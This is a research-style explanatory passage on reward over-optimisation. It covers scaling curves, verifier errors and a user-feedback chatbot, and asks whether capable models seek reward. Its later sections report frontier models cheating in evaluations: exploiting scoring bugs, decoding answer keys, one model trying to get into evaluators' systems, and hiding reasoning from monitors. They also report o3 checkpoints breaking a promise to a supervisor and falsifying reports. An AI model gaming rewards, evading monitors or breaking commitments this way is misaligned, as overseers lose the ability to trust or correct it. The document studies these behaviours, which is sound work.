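With proxy A, the Boltzmann optimiser and best-of-n first reach true rewards of 0.67 and 0.68, then decline. The restricted method can't concentrate on the rare bad output, so it keeps most of the benefit. With proxy B, the error is on the most common output, and the restriction gives almost no protection. Limits on search therefore help mainly against hacks that are hard to reach. A developer can't tell from the limits alone whether a proxy's hacks are hard to reach.

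A language model's starting habits can matter more than the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the data made nationality useful for the decision, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at it through the tone of the rewritten text. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. A perfect optimiser would have mentioned nationality openly to collect the reward, but the model still didn't. They think this was because it rarely did so before training.

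Bad behaviour can also come from too little optimisation. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a grid world in which an agent should reach a goal, but the reward function mistakenly gives 5 points for entering a pit. The trained agent went into the pit, which looks like reward hacking. A perfect optimiser, though, would have gone to the goal, which even under the faulty reward was worth 6.38 from the start, compared with about 4.0 for the pit. The pit was closer and entering it ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Calculating the optimal policy, where feasible, is therefore a good way to find out whether the reward or the training is at fault.

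### Looking further ahead

An agent can also miss a hack because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. Farquhar and colleagues use this deliberately. Their method trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, not on what actually happens later. In one grid world, the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent blocks the camera with one of the two boxes, it can score with both. Agents learned to do this when they optimised over longer horizons, but not over short ones.

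In a coding task, a language model wrote its own tests and then a program to pass them. Under both ordinary training and the short-sighted method, the model sometimes hacked the task by writing tests that were too easy. Only ordinary training reinforced this hack, because the short-sighted method didn't credit the test-writing step with the points the program earned later. Trying a hack therefore isn't enough for a model to learn it.

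Planning horizon is one possible measure of optimisation pressure, but increasing it can lower even the proxy reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which the agent chooses between two paths at the start. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91 in total, one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns −91, and one that looks all three steps ahead earns 91 again. Planning horizon therefore fails the condition in Cross and colleagues' definition of an optimiser that more power never lowers the expected proxy reward, so their limit results can't be applied by simply replacing power with planning horizon.

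A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. An agent that looks two steps ahead can still carry out a longer hack if the early steps happen to earn reward within that horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than finding a hack by planning for it, but they haven't proved that it can't happen.

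## What do measured over-optimisation curves show?

To measure over-optimisation, researchers have to estimate the true reward again at every level of optimisation pressure, which is expensive if people do the judging. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model instead of human judges. Their experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but many later studies borrow their design or formulas.

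The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter model originally built for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or the reinforcement learning method PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

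### Two formulas and their peaks

As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b are positive, and they depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

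| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |
| Gain left at twice the peak's KL | 83% of the peak | 92% of the peak |

The last two rows don't depend on a or b. Both formulas give a broad peak, so an engineer who overshoots it somewhat loses little.

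Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is flawed because its slope is infinite at d = 0, but the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed another constant. Neither the best-of-n formula nor the reinforcement learning formula describes the proxy reward well.

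### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit every proxy size, while b fell as the proxy grew. The peak is very sensitive to b. If a is 1, for example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

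Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and size made little difference to over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. For the gold reward, the penalty acted much as stopping early would, by keeping the final policy closer to the initial policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

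Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it, so a KL budget found for one method is a poor guide to another. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher proxy reward and a higher gold reward.

The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests a remedy. Suppose developers split a run of total distance d into m equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

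m · (d/m) · (a − b·ln(d/m)) = d·(a − b·ln d) + b·d·ln m

The extra term grows without limit as m increases, so the formula can't be right for very short stages, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three.

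### Where the formulas stop working

Both formulas go to minus infinity as d goes to infinity. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the b term, which they say results in "an unbounded loss of utility" in the limit of optimisation, and they compare it with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. But their measurements can't establish such a limit. A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many responses, so the average gold reward can't fall below the score of the worst response.

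Best-of-n can't reach the distances where the formula predicts unlimited loss. As n grows, it almost always picks the response with the highest proxy reward, and its KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of one over that response's starting probability. If that probability is one in 10³⁰, for example, the maximum is 69 nats.

The formulas would also fail for an unbounded gold reward with normal tails. Gao and colleagues scale the gold reward to have a variance of 1, so by the square-root KL bound its average can't fall by more than √2·d. The best-of-n formula predicts a fall larger than this bound once d exceeds (a + √2)/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the predicted reward peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and the formula breaks the bound at 93 nats, or about 10⁴¹ draws. That many draws is impractical, so the formula could be accurate at every n used in practice and still be wrong in the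 limit.

There is a good reason for a formula of this shape to work close to the start. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that for small KL divergences the Boltzmann optimiser's gain in true reward is approximately

A·√KL + B·KL

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula. A is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy and true reward, and the true reward's standard deviation. B measures how the gains begin to speed up or slow down. Both can be calculated from the starting policy's outputs.

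The railway junction shows how badly a formula like this can extrapolate. With the earlier starting probabilities, A is 0.27 and B is −0.034. At 0.1 nats, the formula predicts a gain of 0.082, close to the actual gain of 0.080. Extended further, it predicts that true value peaks at 1.19 at 15.5 nats, but the actual peak is at 0.66 nats and no state is worth more than 0.9. The crash is so rare at the start that it hardly affects A or B, yet it determines the rest of the curve. Choi and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation. They checked their formula only up to 0.10 nats, and they take a negative B to mean that gains are slowing, not that a fall is coming.

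The measured declines show that the proxies' errors weren't both normal and independent of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is the extremal fault in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. The curves don't show where the gold reward would end up. It could return to its starting level, as it does with independent heavy-tailed errors, or fall to its minimum, as with a catastrophic proxy. The two outcomes could look the same over the first 10 nats.

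### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Methods such as DPO train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found similar curves. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. As a stand-in for true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

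This win rate rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference policy. Under weak constraints, models did best after training on a quarter of the data, and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data don't favour either formula. *RePO* (2025) fits the reinforcement learning formula to another direct method after replacing d with the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses. If the same formula fits with a different quantity on the horizontal axis, it is probably just a convenient description of a hump-shaped curve. Since a win rate can't fall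 below zero, the formula must eventually fail here too.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that don't determine a single best policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two comparisons of the first and second, with opposite results. If the reference policy gives those two responses equal probability, DPO's objective requires only that the trained policy does too. A policy that gives nearly all its probability to the third response, which appears in neither comparison, meets this requirement as well as one that gives that response none. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that weren't in the data.

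### How much does more preference data help?

Aouad and colleagues propose a law for how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt. The reference policy also knows nothing about the rewards. No policy within K nats of it can then gain more than

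σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with K is the square-root KL bound again. The other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ·√(2 ln N).

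If σ is 1 and pM is 1,000, a policy can gain at most 3.9, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats doesn't raise this limit. With a thousand times as much data, the limit rises only to 5.4. A developer can get a gain of the same order by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, since these comparisons are enough to rank them. This also works when the labels are noisy, though the guaranteed gain is smaller.

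The bound levels off as the budget K grows, while measured curves often fall. The two are consistent because the bound describes the best policy within the budget, and a larger budget still allows every policy that a smaller one did. The proxy in the proof also gives each response its expected gold reward given the data, so unlike a learned reward model, it does not overrate uncompared responses on average.

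For example, suppose a proxy scores 100 compared responses perfectly but gives a million others random scores with the same spread. The reference policy chooses from each group half the time. Best-of-10 then picks a compared response about half the time and gains about 0.77. Best-of-100,000 almost always picks an uncompared response with a random score above 4, so the gain falls to almost nothing. If a proxy built from the same data scored all the uncompared responses as average, the gain would not decline, because best-of-100,000 would find the best of the 100 compared responses and gain about 2.5.

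The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest training set had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, the researchers sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also tried Boltzmann reweighting of the same responses. With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained about 95% to 96%.

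The peak clearly grows slowly with data, but it is harder to confirm that it grows with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy without noise, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and plain ln M explained 99.0%. The two are hard to tell apart because each explains 99.8% of the variation in the other over the ten dataset sizes tested. With noisy labels, plain ln M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies without noise.

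Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the fit can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also used the gold reward to find the best n, which a developer couldn't do. The law therefore predicts how well a carefully tuned search can do, but not what happens to a search that continues past its peak. The experiment involved no policy training or human judges, which they leave to future work.

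### What a gold model cannot reveal

Gao and colleagues print the answers that one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses drawn | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold reward collapses and then recovers to a new high. Most people would say performance never recovered, since the sponge is the right answer. This is a single question, and averages over many questions are much smoother, but averaging doesn't remove an error that the gold model makes consistently.

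A gold-reward experiment counts the gold model's errors as correct, so it leaves out any over-optimisation caused by the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work. Human labels have the same gap, because people can prefer something that only looks right. In one case, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

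The gold model and the proxies may also share mistakes. If both overvalue long answers, the gold reward can keep rising after people would have noticed a decline. In Gao and colleagues' study, all the reward models had the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned directly from the gold model's labels. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama gold model and Qwen proxies, which may reduce the overlap. A gold model can also underrate unusual answers that people would like. Its scores are probably least reliable at high optimisation pressure, where responses differ most from its training data and where researchers most need accurate measurements to test a limit result.

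### When the right answer is known

Some tasks let a computer calculate the true reward exactly. In Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a language model with 4 billion parameters explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers can work out which features of a request determined each decision. The true reward is high when the explanation cites those features and no others. The model started at 0.73 and trained for 150 steps on one of several rewards:

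| Training reward | What it fails to check | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.84 and 0.91 in two runs |
| Coarse categories | Differences between related features | 0.84 and 0.81 in two runs |
| Decision only | All the cited reasons | 0.71 |
| Recall only | Whether irrelevant features are cited | 0.69 |
| Sufficiency | Whether irrelevant features are cited | 0.67 |

The sufficiency reward checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. A model can satisfy it by citing almost every feature, and late in training the model might cite eight features where three mattered. The proxy reward reached 0.94 while the true reward fell. The decision-only reward caused little change because nearly every response already stated the right decision and earned the full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. A perfect optimiser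 of that reward could have ended up giving any reasons, because all reasons earn the same reward.

A reward's accuracy alone didn't predict how much harm it did. Before training, the sufficiency reward scored the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time, compared with 50% for the decision-only reward, but it did more harm. Arunkumar and colleagues found that to predict the harm, they also needed to know whether a reward tended to score explanations too high and how often it gave every response the same score. In all ten repeat runs, the sufficiency reward led to a lower true reward than the exact reward did, and in seven of them the difference was more than two standard errors. The size of the loss varied in ways they couldn't explain.

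In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study automated checkers that accept every correct response but also some wrong ones. Correctness falls when the share of wrong answers among accepted responses grows fast enough to outweigh the rise in acceptance. If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%, correctness falls from 48% to 42%. They observed this pattern in a language model. They also prove that no analysis of the training record can reveal the fall, because the prompts, responses and checker's verdicts it contains would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. A developer who has only the proxy's curve therefore needs outside information about correctness to find where it peaks.

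A small amount of outside information may greatly reduce over-optimisation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy collapsed late in training when the reward relied on a model's own evaluations. Giving the evaluator the right answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

A better checker can also postpone the decline. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical questions with two checkers, one that agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time and one that agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker checker, the score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger one, the score was still rising when training ended, so we can't tell whether it would have peaked later.

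Changing a judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used language models as judges to choose the best of 16 programs, then tested which programs worked. One Llama model undervalued its chosen programs by 0.11 on average when told to be strict and overvalued them by 0.72 when told to be lenient. These figures measure disappointment, the gap between score and correctness, and don't show that stronger selection made the programs worse.

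### Measurements with people

Choi and colleagues tested their formula on existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items, then predicted how much the average rating of the rest would rise if they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. At 0.10 nats, the average gain for summaries was 0.215, and the typical forecast error was 0.017. For translations, the gain was 0.85 and the error was 0.085. But 0.10 nats is very little optimisation, and even best-of-2 usually exceeds it. The human ratings therefore support the rising part of the curve, but the results don't reach a peak.

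Meta tested much stronger optimisation on its users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a chatbot message with a heart emoji. They then trained three chatbot models, giving this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. They released the models to randomly assigned users, and each model received at least a million prompts.

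| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most heavily optimised model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. These goodbyes explain only part of the drop in helpfulness, since a larger weight on hearts also weakens optimisation for the other goals, and the helpfulness score itself comes from a reward model.

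Han and colleagues had good evidence for their reward model. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions from real users, and optimising against it did produce more hearts. But hearts were a poor measure of what users needed from the conversation. The model that kept saying goodbye scored best of the three on heart reactions.

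## Do more capable systems come closer to the perfect optimiser?

The measured curves stop at modest optimisation pressure, while the limit results assume unlimited pressure. People who treat the limit results as warnings usually bridge this gap by claiming that AI systems will behave more like perfect optimisers of their proxy rewards as they become more capable. Wang and colleagues, for example, offer a hypothesis for why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. In their account, a reward reduces many human concerns to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same, and strong optimisation finds whichever is easier to produce. They expect hacks to escalate with capability, from padding answers to tampering with the tests.

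The claim about progress can mean at least three things:

- The *training claim* is that training a more capable system finds policies with higher proxy reward.
- The *search claim* is that a more capable model searches harder for high-scoring actions while it works on a task.
- The *motive claim* is that a more capable model comes to want reward, or the approval of whatever grades it.

A high proxy reward doesn't require search or goals, since a small network can reach one through habits. A chatbot can also search hard for a loophole in a task its developers never trained it on.

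### Small agents and sudden drops

The cleanest evidence for the training claim is fairly old. It comes from experiments that Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published in 2022, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cited later that year. They trained agents with flawed proxies in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied capability by changing network size, training length, how finely the agent could choose its actions and how noisy its observations were.

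More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The proxy was the average speed of all the cars, and the true reward depended on the average commuting time. Smaller networks merged into the traffic, but larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged. This kept the average speed high because most of the cars were already on the motorway and could keep moving quickly, but it left the stopped car stuck.

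The proxy stayed the same, so the difference in capability is the natural explanation for the drop. But this supports only the training claim, because the experiments did not test whether the agents wanted reward or searched for hacks at run time. A sudden drop also doesn't require a near-perfect optimiser. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for language models before 2024, so the rate of a difficult hack should jump once models can carry it out.

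Capability doesn't always have this effect. When Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model, for example, size made little difference to over-optimisation.

### Why a stronger model may cheat less

Evaluators usually measure how often a model hacks, but a perfect optimiser wouldn't always hack. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 if a program passes some tests. A model can try to solve the task honestly or to exploit the tests. The next table uses invented success rates. The last column is for a Boltzmann optimiser with k = 10 that starts out equally likely to try either approach.

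| Model and task | Honest attempt passes | Exploit passes | Exact maximiser | Boltzmann chance of exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 5% | Honest | 38% |
| Middling model | 40% | 80% | Exploits | 98% |
| Strong model | 98% | 90% | Honest | 31% |
| Strong model, harder task | 30% | 90% | Exploits | 99.8% |

The exact maximiser always picks the option with the higher proxy reward, yet its hacking rate goes from 0 to 100% and back to 0 as the model improves. Models could therefore be approaching a perfect optimiser even if their hacking rate falls, and a rising rate doesn't show that they are. Comparing models on tasks where hacking yields clearly more proxy reward than honest work would be more informative.

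Some evidence suggests that difficulty matters in this way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't hack standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. In another case, evaluators accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluators' own systems.

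### Hacking rates in frontier models

That impossible task comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analyses tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules limit what the model may attack and how. AISI counted any attempt to go outside those rules as cheating, whether or not the attempt worked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

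| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks that training methods, including alignment training, have a large effect. The differences between the three GPT models are too small to show a trend. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, so its rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The rates are also lower bounds, because the language model AISI used to detect cheating may have missed some.

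Other comparisons give conflicting results. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except among GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same general trend, except among Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, found that more capable models hack less.

How often a model hacks depends at least as much on the task as on the model. In early 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one coding test. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a different test, which classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. Neither figure is meaningfully comparable with AISI's.

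These rates are weak evidence about the motive claim, but how the models cheated is relevant to the search claim. When Qwen's developers blocked some of the commands that agents were using to find answers online, the agents tried others. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answer key and tried to decode it. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. This is real search, since the model had to find a new route while working, but its sixteen failures show that it was far from a perfect optimiser.

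Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain this behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, even though they showed awareness that users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked. On one task, a model hacked in 80% of runs. The rate was the same when the instructions said not to cheat, and was 95% when they said to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

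### Better rewards or better models?

Successive generations of a frontier model differ in capability, but also in their reward, training tasks and safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Pan and colleagues' experiments are more useful for isolating these effects, although their agents were much simpler.

Reward design alone can visibly change a model's behaviour, so such a change need not reflect greater capability. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. As Rogero recounts, OpenAI traced this to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to text about such creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting text to train later models, which made the habit stronger.

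Better rewards can also reduce hacking. Rogero finds general agreement that models hack less when tests and training environments are harder to exploit. A newer model may therefore hack less because its developers closed the loopholes that its predecessor learned to use.

Xu's analysis of near ties suggests that even a small change in the reward could give two equally capable generations of models very different hacking rates, because honest reasoning and a shortcut can earn the same reward if only the final answer is checked.

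Some adjustments only hide the problem. Developers can monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers and penalise plans to cheat, but Rogero notes that building this monitor into the reward can teach the model to conceal its reasoning while it keeps hacking. METR had a similar worry after its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same set-up. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious. If future models misbehaved much less, it might worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A low measured rate can mean that the model is more honest, that the tests are better or that the hacks are harder to see.

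### Optimising the instructions instead of the model

Over-optimisation doesn't require any change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, kept the weights of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B fixed and optimised its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Their method has three steps, which it repeats many times:

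1. The Qwen model attempts a batch of tasks using the current prompt.
2. A more advanced model reads the attempts and their rewards, and writes a revised prompt.
3. If the new prompt earns more reward on the same tasks, it joins a pool of candidates for further revision.

One environment had multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The proxy rewarded the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the others. A perfect optimiser of this proxy would earn a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.5, while a model that answered every question correctly would earn a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1. In another environment, the proxy favoured agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. In the third, it favoured leaving out criticisms of an answer when those criticisms might influence the judge.

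As the prompts' proxy reward rose, hacking generally increased and true reward fell. Using a language model to remove the hacking instructions from the final prompts raised true reward and lowered proxy reward.

This supports a version of the training claim in which the policy is the model together with its prompt. The Qwen model's weights stayed fixed throughout. It only followed instructions, so the results don't depend on the model having reward as a goal.

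The experiment also shows that a search can fall short of the maximum. The results on falling true reward come from runs in which the researchers told the prompt-writing model to look for hacks. Without that instruction, the advanced models seemed less likely to suggest hacks, probably because of their alignment training. Even with this help, no prompt matched the proxy reward from reinforcement learning in two of the three environments, although reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many attempts by the Qwen model. A more capable model may find more hacks, but only if its training or instructions lead it to look for them.

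### Does training on reward produce a desire for it?

The best-known objection to the motive claim is in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. He argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that care mainly about reward, because reward strengthens whatever in the policy led to it.

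Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the processes that recognised the rubbish and picked it up. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward unless those thoughts were already helping to produce the behaviour. The robot might later find out what the button does, but pressing it wouldn't get any rubbish into the bin. Pressing it might even make the robot stop caring about rubbish, which gives the robot a reason not to press it.

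Turner also argues against treating limit results as predictions. Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume the algorithm takes account of every available reward, however remote. A real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action, so it may never learn about an enormous reward it has no reason to seek. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise expected reward, does pursue such rewards, but Turner knows of no real trained system whose limiting form is AIXI.

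Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that care mainly about reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

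*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that AI systems with very different motives can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A model might earn a high proxy reward because it wants reward, because earning it serves some other long-term goal, or because it has learned a collection of useful habits. This is a good argument against inferring a model's motive from the behaviour that training selects, but it doesn't refute the claim that training favours behaviour that earns a high proxy reward. For example, training on users' clicks could have made GPT-4o sycophantic whether or not the model wanted approval.

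A model's motive matters more once it leaves training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. In Turner's red goal example, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects both earn the highest training reward, but they behave differently once someone paints the goal blue. Even a perfect optimiser of the training reward could end up with either policy, so a theorem about maximising that reward can't predict how the agent will behave after the change.

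Training might still favour wanting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as a simple goal that requires no unnecessary intermediate reasoning, though the same is true of several related motives. *Physics of RL* formally describes how training on varied tasks could favour patterns of thought that are useful in all of them. With 100 equally common tasks, for instance, training can reinforce a habit specific to one task in at most 1% of attempts, but it could reinforce a habit of asking what the grader wants in every attempt where that habit helped. Turner accepted in 2022 that broad training might have this effect.

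One part of the original argument is also weaker for language models. They are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he hadn't yet analysed this case.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Observing behaviour alone can't separate a model that wants to please its grader from one that wants to do the task well, as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate the two by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

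1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader as preferring one behaviour and another authority as preferring the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured the difference in their behaviour.

The second authority is needed because a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style might reasonably infer that users like it too.

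They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints on average sided more strongly with the grader against each of three other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed relatively little during training, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on some evaluations but small or uncertain on others.

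The researchers then tested something more serious. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A perfect optimiser of believed reward would break its promise 100% of the time when it believed the grader rewards completion, and 0% of the time when it believed otherwise. This belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A task about falsifying reports gave a similar result.

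This is the most direct evidence for the motive claim so far, but it doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. Breaking the promise also completed the coding task, so the model never had to choose between reward and completion. The method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

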